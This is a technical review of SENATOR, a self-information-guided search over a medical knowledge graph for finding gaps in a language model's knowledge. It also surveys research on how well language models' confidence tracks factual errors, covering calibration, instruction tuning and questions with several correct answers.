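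Learning a fact can raise structural entropy. If training lifts the probability of TSHR from 1/16 to 1/4, all three triples score 2 bits. The uncertainty is then spread more evenly, so structural entropy rises from 1.75 to 1.79 bits. If the model instead forgets the gene and its probability falls to 1/256, structural entropy falls to 1.63 bits. Either the volume or the average score per triple is a better measure of progress between rounds of training.

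Another difficulty is that the rewards may not change between rounds, even when the model has learned a great deal. If a round of training halved the score of every triple in the graph, all the shares would stay the same, so a second search over that graph would use the same rewards as the first.

Adding up scores by entity also hides which fact is responsible for a high total. Suppose four entities form a ring, each linked to two neighbours. If every link scores 4 bits, each entity totals 8 bits. If the links alternate between 7.8 and 0.2 bits, each entity still totals 8 bits, and structural entropy is 2 bits in both rings. But in the second ring, the model gives two of the facts a probability of 0.87 and the other two less than 0.005, so a path through it would mix facts the model has learned with facts it may lack.

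### Searching for paths

The number of paths grows very quickly with their length. If every entity had 30 neighbours, there would be 810,000 four-step paths from one entity. Monte Carlo tree search is a standard way to explore such a large set of choices without checking all of them. It became well known through Go programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo.

The algorithm builds a tree of the choices it has tried. In each round, it follows the most promising branch to the edge of the tree, adds a new step there, and continues for a while, often at random, to estimate how good that step is. It then passes the resulting reward back along the branch and updates the average for every step on the way. Many versions use the following formula to decide which branch is most promising:

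priority = average reward + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here, *N* is the number of times the search has reached the current position, *n* is the number of times it has taken a particular step from there, and *c* is a constant the user sets. The second term is large for steps the search has rarely taken, so the search later retries steps that scored poorly at first.

In SENATOR, a step follows an edge from one entity to another. The immediate reward for reaching an entity is −log₂ (*d*/vol), shown in the last column of the four-node table. The reward is 3 for levothyroxine and fatigue but 2 for TSHR, even though the model gives TSHR the lowest probability among the objects.

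The priority formula determines the order of visits in a simple search on this graph, with one-step paths from hypothyroidism and *c* set to 1.4. The first three visits go to the three neighbours in turn, and the next six alternate between levothyroxine and fatigue. On the tenth visit, the search returns to TSHR, whose priority has risen to 4.08 while it went unvisited, compared with 4.04 for each of the other two. The search explores all three neighbours, but most of its visits go to the two facts that the model knows better.

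This happens because the method takes a logarithm twice. The first gives improbable facts a high score in bits, and the second turns an entity's small share of those bits into a large reward. Equivalently, the reward is the self-information of finding the walker at a given entity. The walker tends to follow uncertain facts, so it is unlikely to be at an entity whose facts the model predicts confidently, and the reward there is high.

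Wei and colleagues still describe the search in the abstract of the NeurIPS version as exploring regions where the model lacks knowledge of the domain. But between two entities with the same number of triples, the reward in the May 2025 version has the opposite effect. Their instructions for the code describe the program as exploring the "maximum entropy path". This could equally mean a path with a high sum of −log₂ (*d*/vol) or one with a high sum of the full terms in the entropy formula, −(*d*/vol) log₂ (*d*/vol), and which one it means makes a big difference.

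### Which entities the reward favours

The three diseases below are invented and belong to a graph with a volume of 10,000 bits.

| Disease | Triples | Bits per triple | Total bits | Reward | Full entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, well known to the model | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 8.4 | 0.025 |
| Rare, badly known | 2 | 10 | 20 | 9.0 | 0.018 |
| Rare, well known | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 0.0008 |

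The rare disease that the model knows well gets by far the highest reward. Using the full entropy term would reverse the order, because that term grows with an entity's share until the share reaches about 0.37, and hardly any entity in a large graph has a share that big. But the common disease would then come first, because a hundred small scores add up to more than two large ones. Of the numbers in the table, only the average score per triple identifies the disease that the model knows badly.

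An entity's total therefore depends heavily on how many triples the graph has for it, including those where it is the object. For example, a symptom such as fatigue is linked to many diseases, and each link adds a few bits to its total.

This dependence might have helped SENATOR by accident. Entities with few triples tend to have small totals and therefore large rewards, and they are often obscure ones that language models know little about. In the table, the reward ranks the rare, badly known disease above the common one. If this is how the search finds useful material, a search that only counted each entity's triples might work about as well and take much less computation, because it wouldn't need to run a language model.

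Wei and colleagues' program first sets up a subgraph to search and lets the user choose how deep to go. If vol covers only this subgraph, the rewards can't be compared across subgraphs. A search around a disease the model has learned well would give rewards just as high as a search around one it has barely learned, for the same reason that multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the rewards. The method would then need some other way to decide where to start.

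### From paths to questions

After the search, SENATOR turns its chosen paths into question-answer pairs. *DeepDive* (2025), which describes a similar way to make training questions for AI agents that search the web, points out that the triples in a graph are traceable, so the answers are easier to verify than when a model writes the questions entirely by itself.

A correct triple doesn't guarantee a correct question. Wei and colleagues examined a sample of 501 pairs and found that 62% were valid before filtering. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 58% and 66%, so more than a third of the raw pairs were invalid. In one of the paper's examples, the generated output doesn't match the input path.

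A pair with a false answer could teach the model something untrue. If the answer is true but unrelated to the path, training on the pair might still raise exam scores, but that improvement wouldn't be evidence that the search had found a gap. How much either error matters depends on how many bad pairs the filter removes.

### Results on medical tests

Wei and colleagues tested SENATOR on two small open-weight models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, with synthetic training sets of 26,000 and 128,000 samples. They compared three versions of each model: the base model, a version tuned on existing medical instructions, and the full version with the synthetic data. The instruction data came from PMC-LLaMA, an earlier project to adapt a language model to medicine.

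The tests included MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They also included PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer to a research question, and the genetics questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts. The table gives the average of five test scores, in percent.

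| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Full version | Gain over instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42.31 | 42.39 | 47.38 | 4.99 points |
| Qwen2-7B | 48.32 | 47.67 | 52.74 | 5.07 points |

Instruction tuning alone changed little, with Llama-3 gaining 0.08 points and Qwen2 losing 0.65. The instruction data contained many medical questions, including some from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, so the instruction-tuned models had already been trained on the format of three of the tests. (These collections have separate training questions, so the models didn't necessarily see the test questions.) Familiarity with the format is therefore unlikely to explain the full version's whole gain of about five points, and something in the synthetic data seems to have helped.

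The average makes the improvement look more general than it was, at least for Qwen2. It is a plain mean of the five scores, so genetics counts for a fifth of it regardless of how many questions that subset has. Genetics scores move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would on a test with 40 questions. Qwen2 scored 17.5 points higher on genetics than it did with instruction tuning, equivalent to seven questions out of 40, and this added 3.5 points to its average gain. Its average gain across the other four scores was only about 2 points.

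The seven-question difference could be luck, depending on how the two versions of Qwen2 differed on individual questions. If the full version gained seven correct answers and lost none, a difference at least this lopsided in either direction would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. If it gained 11 and lost four, the score would be the same, but the figure would be about 12%. The standard English test in MedQA has 1,273 questions, so in a plain average of the two test scores, one genetics question would count as much as about 32 MedQA questions.

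Qwen2's score on PubMedQA fell after it was trained on the chosen facts. This is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than a fall on MedQA would have been, because PubMedQA in its usual form supplies an abstract with each question, and the model can often find the answer there. But the fall shows that the training didn't help on every test, and the training may have made the model slightly worse at reading evidence.

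### Did the search cause the gains?

Unlike the instruction-tuned version, the full version was trained on additional data, the data came from a medical knowledge graph, and a search guided by the model's own scores chose the paths. Each of these differences could raise exam results. The table shows only their combined effect, but the case for using self-information depends on the effect of the search alone.

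Wei and colleagues came closer to testing the search when they swapped the two models' synthetic data, so that each model trained on data chosen from the other's apparent gaps. This also helped. The two models may have similar gaps, since they learned from large and probably overlapping collections of text, which may contain little about the same rare diseases. Or new questions from SPOKE may help either model, whichever paths they come from. The swap can't separate these explanations, because a score-guided search chose the data with or without it.

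If the guided search did clearly better than random paths, the scores would have contributed something. A fair comparison would start from the same entities, take random paths of the same length, write the same number of pairs with the same prompt and filter, and fine-tune the same model. Ideally, it would also match the random paths for how many triples their entities have, since the reward depends heavily on that number. Wei and colleagues report no comparison with random paths in the May 2025 version.

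Later work gives some reason to think that random paths would compete well with SENATOR's method. *DeepDive* uses random walks on a knowledge graph to create questions that require many steps of searching, and has a language model choose the next entity so that the path makes sense. *GraphWalker* (2026) uses random walks to build 15,000 examples for training models to answer questions from a graph. It only allows a step if the number of entities the relation leads to is within set limits, which avoids both trivial links and links with too many possible destinations. Neither project chooses its paths by measuring what the model already knows. Both train models for tasks other than SENATOR's, so their results don't show how well random paths would have done on SENATOR's medical tests.

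There is also some evidence for choosing training data by what a model lacks. *Diagnosing and Remedying Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs via Label-free Curricular Meaningful Learning* describes LaMer, which uses a different entropy measure to find gaps and matched competing methods with only 40% of the training data. That result supports targeted training in general, but LaMer doesn't use SENATOR's reward or search.

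In the May 2025 version, Wei and colleagues also don't report a more basic check, whether the model gets high-scoring triples wrong. Testing this would take much less compute than a full round of training. A tester could draw a few hundred triples at each of several scores, say 1, 3, 5 and 10 bits, ask the model for the missing object under several wordings, and count the failures. If failures became much more common as the score rose, self-information would be a useful guide to factual gaps even if SENATOR's reward makes poor use of it. Otherwise, correcting the reward would only make the search more reliable at finding high-scoring facts, many of which the model might already know.

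## How well does confidence track actual errors?

SENATOR's search assumes that a model tends to get a fact wrong when it gives the recorded object a low probability. Kissling and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on a closely related question: how often models are right at each level of confidence in their top answer. Their measure differs from the self-information of the recorded object, but both come from the same kind of probabilities, so neither would help find gaps if those probabilities had little to do with being right.

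### Three estimates of confidence

Kissling and colleagues used BEAR, which has 7,731 facts in 60 relations. In 46 of them, several subjects can share an object, and the model chooses from 6.5 candidates on average. In the other 14, each object belongs to only one subject, and the model chooses from 60 candidates. They tested ten causal and six masked models with 109 million to 7 billion parameters.

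Base confidence is the highest probability among the candidates. Margin confidence is the difference between the highest and the second-highest. For the capital of Uganda, where Kampala had 0.65 and Bandar Seri Begawan 0.26, base confidence is 0.65 and margin confidence is 0.39.

The paraphrase average uses five templates per relation. Suppose a model answers Kampala on four templates, with base confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and Thimphu on the fifth, with 0.4. A plurality vote selects Kampala. Its average confidence is the sum of its four values divided by five, or 0.64, so the one disagreement lowers the average. Kissling and colleagues also tried selecting the answer with the lowest base confidence. That rule selects Thimphu, with an average confidence of 0.4 divided by five, or 0.08.

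### Most models are overconfident

Gemma 2B, a small causal model from Google, has an adaptive calibration error of 0.113 with base confidence, 0.053 with margin confidence and 0.032 with the paraphrase average under the lowest-confidence rule. Its base confidence therefore differs from the true share of correct answers by about 11 percentage points on average, and its paraphrase average differs by about 3. Kissling and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as well calibrated. The table gives these three errors for six other models, also with the lowest-confidence rule for the paraphrase average.

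| Model | Type | Accuracy | Base | Margin | Paraphrase average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Causal | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| OPT 6.7B | Causal | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal | 25.3% | 0.240 | 0.128 | 0.068 |
| GPT-2 medium | Causal | 18.4% | 0.249 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| BERT-base | Masked | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.144 |

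Most of this error is overconfidence. BERT-base is right about 18% of the time, so an overconfidence error of 0.454 means its base confidence averages about 0.64.

The Brier score, where lower is better, shows whether base confidence is still informative despite this. It can be compared with the score from giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. For Gemma 7B, this constant would score about 0.235, and base confidence does much better at 0.133. For GPT-2 medium, the constant would score about 0.150, and base confidence does worse at 0.218, at least until someone corrects its overconfidence.

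Margin confidence reduces overconfidence mainly by lowering every value. With two candidates, a base confidence of *p* becomes a margin of 2*p* − 1, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With more candidates, the ranking can change, but not necessarily for the better. Gemma 7B's calibration error falls from 0.077 to 0.046, while its Brier score stays almost the same (0.133 and 0.134). It seems to have lost about as much in discrimination as it gained in calibration, which would not help a search that only ranks facts.

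The paraphrase average uses new information because it depends on whether the model gives the same answer under other wordings, but it takes about five times as much computation. The lowest-confidence rule can discard an answer that four out of five wordings agree on, as in the Kampala example. Its calibration error is probably low partly because it selects doubtful answers that are wrong, which improves the match between confidence and accuracy without improving the answers.

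Causal models are better calibrated than masked ones of similar accuracy. The causal model had the better (lower) Brier score in all five pairs that Kissling and colleagues matched. With margin confidence, GPT-2 medium scored 0.179 and BERT-base 0.276.

### Rejecting the least confident answers

A user can discard answers with low confidence. For Gemma 7B, Kissling and colleagues found that combining a plurality vote with a threshold of 0.1 on the paraphrase average raised accuracy by 8 percentage points while rejecting only 10% of the answers.

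The rejected answers matter most when searching for gaps. Out of 100 answers from Gemma 7B, about 62 are right and 38 are wrong. Rejecting 10 answers for low confidence can raise accuracy by about 8 points only if almost all of the 10 are wrong. The other 90 then contain about 28 errors. Confidence below the threshold is therefore a reliable sign of an error, but about seven in ten errors have confidence above it.

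A stricter rule accepts an answer only if the model gives it under all five wordings. This rule raised accuracy among accepted answers by about 20 points for most models, compared with a plurality vote. But Gemma 7B gave the same answer under all five wordings for only about 40% of the facts, OPT 6.7B for 30% and GPT-2 XL for 16%.

### Adding "possibly" or "certainly"

Kissling and colleagues also inserted words of doubt or certainty into the templates, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan". If a model's probabilities reflected the meaning of "possibly", they would become more evenly spread across the candidates, which would reduce overconfidence. This happened only in some of the larger models, and the effect was small. Calibration error fell by 0.014 for Gemma 2B, 0.006 for Gemma 7B and 0.004 for OPT 6.7B. It rose for most of the smaller models. "Certainly" made calibration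 worse for both small and large models.

Numbers in the sentence lowered accuracy more. Starting it with "I'm 25% confident that" cut Gemma 7B's accuracy by 15 points. Unusual wording can evidently change which answer the model ranks first as well as how much probability it gives that answer, so a tester can't correct the model's overconfidence on a cloze prompt just by adding words of doubt.

### The length of the candidate list

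The good results above depend on the list of candidates. For relations with 60 candidates, Kissling and colleagues drew shorter lists from the full set. As they added candidates, both accuracy and confidence fell. In causal models, confidence fell faster, so overconfidence shrank. In masked models, accuracy fell faster at first, and the calibration error rose before levelling off at 15 to 20 candidates.

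Causal models look worse calibrated when the list of candidate answers is short. Each item in Wiki-FACTOR, a test built from Wikipedia passages, has one true continuation and three false ones. Across the ten causal models, the average calibration error with base confidence was 0.475 on Wiki-FACTOR and 0.213 on BEAR. Wiki-FACTOR's continuations are also longer than BEAR's answers, which could have caused the difference. But when Kissling and colleagues cut BEAR's lists to five candidates, models with similar accuracy had similar calibration errors on the two tests. For example, GPT-2 large was right 49% of the time on the shortened BEAR, with an error of 0.33, and OPT 6.7B was right 49% of the time on Wiki-FACTOR, with an error of 0.32.

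Margin confidence also helped much less on Wiki-FACTOR. It lowered the error for all ten models, but the average fell only to 0.446.

### From a closed list to self-information

Kissling and colleagues warn that their calibration errors are unlikely to carry over to settings without a predefined list. The arithmetic shows why. Take a causal model with the object at the end of the sentence, and let *M* be the total probability that the model gives to all the candidates on the list. Dividing an object's open-vocabulary probability by *M* gives its closed-set probability. In bits:

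open-vocabulary self-information = closed-set self-information + log₂(1/*M*)

Suppose two objects each have a closed-set probability of 0.8, or 0.3 bits. If the first object's candidate list has half of the model's total probability (*M* = 0.5), that object scores 1.3 bits in the open vocabulary. If the second object's list has only 2% (*M* = 0.02), that object scores 6.0 bits. The extra bits measure how likely the model is to produce any of the listed names at that point, regardless of which one is correct. They can change the ranking of facts because *M* varies with the subject and the template.

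The best-calibrated measures in the study, margin confidence and the paraphrase average, are also the furthest from self-information. Each combines several probabilities, so its negative logarithm is not the self-information of any answer. Base confidence comes directly from a probability, but it is badly overconfident in many models.

BEAR also leaves out many-to-many relations, in which a subject can have several correct objects. Suppose a disease has four associated genes, and a model that knows all of them gives each a probability of 0.25. Its top answer is always right, but its confidence is only 0.25, so it is underconfident by 75 percentage points. BEAR's results therefore can't show whether models are overconfident or underconfident on such relations, which are common in the medical graph that SENATOR searches.

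### An earlier test with an open vocabulary

Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023), in *Selective-LAMA*, tested rejecting low-confidence answers from BERT and RoBERTa on the original LAMA prompts, without a candidate list. They sorted each model's answers from most to least confident and calculated the error rate among the accepted answers as they accepted more. The area under the resulting curve is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. A random order gives an area about equal to the model's overall error rate.

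BERT-base has similar accuracy on the relations expressed by the templates "The capital of [X] is ___" and "[X] used to communicate in ___", but the two gave very different results.

| | Capital | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.1% | 65.0% |
| Area with a random order | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Area when sorted by confidence | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Area with a perfect order | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Ranking answers by confidence gives about 87% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring over a random one for capitals, but only about 26% for languages. BERT-base's ten most confident capitals were all correct, with probabilities above 0.99 (assuming natural logarithms). Its ten most confident languages had probabilities between about 0.47 and 0.61, and four were marked wrong. One of the four was Cantonese for the Hong Kong film-maker Lau Kar-leung, whose recorded language is Chinese, so part of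 the problem is the answer key.

Answers for many-to-many relations were the hardest to sort by confidence. BERT-base's area was 0.12 for one-to-one relations, 0.43 for many-to-one and 0.61 for many-to-many. Lower accuracy explains much of this rise, because even a perfect ordering of the answers would have given 0.07, 0.30 and 0.46. LAMA also accepts only one object per prompt, so it counts some true answers as errors.

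Yoshikawa and Okazaki compared seven confidence scores and found the plain log probability of the top answer hard to beat. With BERT-base, the gap between the log probabilities of the top two tokens, which is similar to margin confidence, gave almost the same area over all the data (0.548 against 0.545). This agrees with the evidence from Gemma 7B that a margin improves calibration more than ranking.

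### A comparison of estimators

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared sentence probability with other confidence estimators on eight Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 47 billion parameters. They took true statements from LAMA's T-REx facts and made false ones by swapping in another object from the same relation, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each estimator scored true statements above false ones. Half the statements were true, so guessing would score 0.5.

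Average log probability per token beat guessing with every model, but it scored about 0.3 below a trained probe, a small network that learns to predict from the model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Mahaut and colleagues trained their probe on about 54,000 labelled statements from the same collection as the test statements. The probe's score fell by 0.15 to 0.31 on statements from a different collection, PopQA.

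This result is weaker evidence against self-information than it might seem, because Mahaut and colleagues averaged over the whole statement. A true sentence about an obscure person could easily score below a false one about Victor Hugo. Scoring only the object after its prompt removes much of that effect. In their second experiment, they scored only the tokens of PopQA questions, not the answers, so its weak results don't bear on self-information.

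*Truth in Contrast* (2026) describes another way to remove the effect of wording. It compares the likelihood of the same claim under two conditions, one factual and one non-factual, so that errors common to both cancel out. This substantially improved calibration, but discrimination was only about as good as the strongest competing method's. In languages with less training text, discrimination was weak for every method.

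### Larger models

In the study by Kissling and colleagues, larger models were generally better calibrated, mostly because they were more accurate. An overconfident model that gives all its answers similar confidence becomes better calibrated as more of them are right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in confidence that models state in words. Median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every model size, while accuracy rose towards it.

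Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, also found better calibration in a larger model. They asked Qwen2.5 models open-ended trivia questions and used the average probability of the answer's tokens as confidence. The expected calibration error fell from 0.341 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.209 for the 72-billion-parameter one, which is still large. The choice of questions mattered at least as much as size. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 0.17 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Calibration on one set of facts therefore poorly predicts calibration on another.

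### Instruction tuning

All the Qwen2.5 models in that comparison had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor, called a base model, into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this training from the effect of the chat format assistants use. They used the probabilities of the four options in multiple-choice exam questions to calculate the expected calibration error in three conditions.

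| Model | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning added about 13 points of calibration error and the chat format another 3, although both raised accuracy slightly. Tuning increased calibration error less in larger models. Among the base models, size made little difference, and the larger Gemma was worse calibrated than the smaller one.

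Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a similar effect on 22,267 open-ended factual questions, which are closer to cloze prompts. They measured confidence as an average over the answer's tokens and counted the answers above and below 0.95. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.95 or more, correct | 1,406 | 4,996 |
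| Confidence of 0.95 or more, wrong | 38 | 596 |
| Confidence below 0.95, correct | 10,910 | 5,157 |
| Confidence below 0.95, wrong | 9,909 | 11,494 |

Confident errors became about 16 times as common after tuning, partly because the model was confident more often. Confident correct answers also more than tripled. Among confident answers alone, the share of errors rose about fourfold, from 2.6% to 10.7%. For Qwen3 8B, that share rose from 2.6% to 25.6%.

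Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the change in the model's weights, but their own test is less clear. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after tuning with the chat format, and 108 after tuning with a plain completion prompt, so most of the increase disappeared without the chat format. For Mistral 7B, the counts were 63, 1,630 and 864, so about half of the increase remained.

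A cloze prompt is a plain completion, so it avoids the part of the problem that comes from the chat format, but the rest remains with a tuned model. One remedy is to let the tuned model answer and have its base model score the answer. Tan and colleagues found that this cut the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.341 to 0.112 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from 0.209 to 0.044 for the largest. For Llama 3.1 8B on the SQuAD questions, the error was still 0.30 afterwards. Because the probabilities come from the base model, they may also miss knowledge that the tuned model has lost or gained.

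### Choosing a threshold

A tester who has the recorded object can tell whether the model is wrong under one wording, without a threshold, by checking whether another answer comes first. A threshold helps with the harder question of whether the fact is a factual gap, since testing many wordings of every fact takes a lot of computation.

Suppose a model fails on 300 of 1,000 facts under every reasonable wording and can complete the other 700 correctly under at least one. The table shows invented scores for the recorded objects, each a single token, under one wording.

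| Self-information | Factual gaps | Facts the model can give |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 bit | 0 | 350 |
| 1 to 3 bits | 30 | 180 |
| 3 to 6 bits | 90 | 110 |
| 6 to 10 bits | 110 | 45 |
| Above 10 bits | 70 | 15 |

The top row has no gaps because an object scoring below 1 bit is always the model's top answer. The tester then flags every fact that scores above a chosen threshold.

| Threshold | Facts flagged | Real gaps among them | Gaps missed |
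|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 650 | 300 (46%) | 0 |
| 3 bits | 440 | 270 (61%) | 30 |
| 6 bits | 240 | 180 (75%) | 120 |
| 10 bits | 85 | 70 (82%) | 230 |

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a gap is three times as bad as teaching the model something it already knows, a fact is worth flagging when its chance of being a gap is above 25%. That chance is 14% for facts scoring between 1 and 3 bits and 45% for those between 3 and 6 bits, so the threshold should be 3 bits. A tester with a fixed training budget can instead select the highest-scoring facts until the budget runs out.

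These percentages also depend on how common gaps are. If only 100 of the 1,000 facts were gaps and the scores in each column kept the same proportions, a threshold of 6 bits would flag 60 gaps and 77 facts that the model can give. The share of flagged facts that are real gaps would fall from 75% to 44%. A threshold that works on rare diseases can therefore produce mostly false alarms on common ones, where the model has fewer gaps.

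The results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the same confidence threshold can perform very differently on different models. Flagging every answer with confidence below 0.95 misses only 0.4% of the base model's errors, but it flags 94% of all its answers, and fewer than half of those are wrong. For the tuned model, the same threshold misses 4.9% of errors and flags 75% of answers, about 69% of which are wrong. The list of flagged answers is therefore more useful for the tuned model, even though that model is much worse calibrated.

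A labelled sample from the facts under study is therefore a better basis for a threshold than a number from another paper. A tester could estimate the share of gaps in each band of scores to within about 10 percentage points by drawing 100 facts from each band and trying several wordings of each fact. *BAS* (2026) reports that even fairly small labelled samples give most of the benefit of correcting stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the correction cut calibration errors from typically 60–90% to low single digits. It used isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence value with an estimate of the accuracy at that level and never reverses the order of two answers. The method can make a threshold meaningful, but it can't move a confident error above a less confident correct answer in the list of suspected gaps.

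The sample should also cover each relation separately. BERT-base's confidence in its answers about languages peaks at about 0.61, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject all of them, although 65% are correct.

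## What happens when several answers are correct?

A threshold that works for one relation can be impossible to meet for another, because correct answers have to share the probability. A person has one birthplace, so a model that has learned it can give it a probability close to one. Tryptophan, an amino acid, occurs in milk, eggs, nuts and many other foods. These foods split the probability after "Tryptophan is contained in ___", so most of them get a low probability (many bits) even if the model has learned them all.

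### The log₂ *k* limit

Suppose *k* different objects correctly complete the same prompt. Their probabilities add up to one at most, so the average probability is no more than 1/*k*. The average self-information of the objects is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of their probabilities, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. Therefore:

average self-information of the *k* correct objects ≥ log₂ *k*

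The two sides are equal only when every object has a probability of exactly 1/*k*. No object's name may be the beginning of another's, just as when adding up the probabilities of different names for one entity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of different sources of uncertainty in language models, gives the same result for equally likely answers.

| Answer count | Lowest possible average | Lowest possible total |
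|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 8 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 64 bits |
| 64 | 6 bits | 384 bits |

If a compound occurs in 64 foods and a model divides its probability equally among them, each food scores 6 bits. When only one of 64 candidates is correct and the model divides its probability equally among all of them, the correct one also scores 6 bits. The same score can therefore mean that the model has learned every correct answer or that it has learned nothing about which candidate is correct.

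An uneven split lowers the score of one object but raises the average. If two correct objects have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are 0.2 and 3.3 bits, and the average is 1.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

An object scoring 3 bits or less has a probability of at least 1/8, and at most eight objects can have one that high because the probabilities sum to 1. A tester who flags every food scoring above 3 bits would therefore flag at least 56 of the 64 foods, however much the model knows.

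### Foods and compounds in SENATOR

Wei and colleagues print one of the paths that SENATOR's search chose. It starts at hyperphosphatemia (excess phosphate in the blood) and goes to retinol (a form of vitamin A), which the graph lists as unsuitable for that condition. It then goes to hickory nut, tryptophan and cow's milk. The last three of the four links connect a food with a compound. A food contains many compounds, and a common compound occurs in many foods, so the limit is high in both directions.

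SENATOR turned the path into the question "What food contains the compound that is contraindicated in hyperphosphatemia?", with hickory nut as the answer. Wei and colleagues list this pair as a correct example, although their filter should reject questions without a single clear answer. The compound is retinol, which is found in liver, butter and eggs. The entry for hickory nut is doubtful, since plants generally supply carotenoids, which the body converts into retinol.

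Training on a single answer can also make other correct answers less likely. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that when two training examples give different correct answers to the same question, each raises the probability of its own answer and lowers that of the other. A model trained on the hickory nut pair might therefore give liver a lower probability than before, which could produce a false gap in a later search.

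Adding up scores by entity makes the inflation worse. The total for a subject with *k* correct objects is at least *k* log₂ *k* bits, which grows faster than the number of triples. A compound with 64 foods has at least 384 bits from this relation alone, and one with 128 foods has at least 896. By comparison, the rare, poorly known disease from the earlier example has a total of 20 bits.

In that example's 10,000-bit graph, the immediate reward for the compound with 384 bits would be 4.7, about half the disease's. Under the full entropy term, the compound's value would be 0.181, about ten times the disease's. A search using that term would strongly prefer the compound, even though the model has nothing left to learn about it.

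### The MACE experiments

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACE, a benchmark for measuring how having several correct answers affects a model's confidence. Its 12,000 questions cover awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Each subject has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

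All the questions ask for one example, such as "Name one person who received this award between these years". Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the wording. Questions about rivers and languages instead combine up to three subjects, for example by asking for a country that any of three rivers flows through. An answer counts as right if it matches any correct object.

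Wang and colleagues tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on nine models. The table shows four of them for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

| | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Consistency | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Sequence probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Probability of "True" | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
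| Confidence stated in words | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Consistency is the share of 20 sampled answers that agree with the chosen one. Suppose we ask a model 20 times to name a headache drug, and it answers acetaminophen six times, ibuprofen twelve times and gives a wrong answer twice. It is right 18 times out of 20, but acetaminophen has a consistency of only 0.3. If we asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol and the model answered acetaminophen 18 times out of 20, the consistency of that answer would be 0.9.

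Sequence probability is closer to the scores used on cloze prompts. Wang and colleagues call it perplexity and base it on the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Sequence probability fell with more correct answers because the model became less certain about the first token. The entropy over the 20 most likely first tokens rose from 1.22 with one correct answer to 1.68 with six. For the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, the model can start with "Martin" for Martin Perl or "Frederick" for Frederick Reines. The surname is easy to predict after either first name, so averaging over tokens hides much of the uncertainty about which name to give. The total self-information would include all of it.

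Accuracy and confidence moved in opposite directions as the number of correct answers grew, but this didn't always make calibration worse. Sequence probability was about 30 points above accuracy with one correct answer and only 9 points above with six, because splitting probability between correct answers happened to offset some of the model's overconfidence. Consistency was close to accuracy with one correct answer but 26 points below it with six.

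The damage to ranking is clearer. Wang and colleagues calculated AUROC on sets that mixed questions with different numbers of correct answers. The last row of the table shows their own method, explained below.

| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 answer only | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.753 |
| Sequence probability | 0.809 | 0.794 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
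| Probability of "True" | 0.729 | 0.701 | 0.676 | 0.667 |
| Aggregated samples | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.767 |

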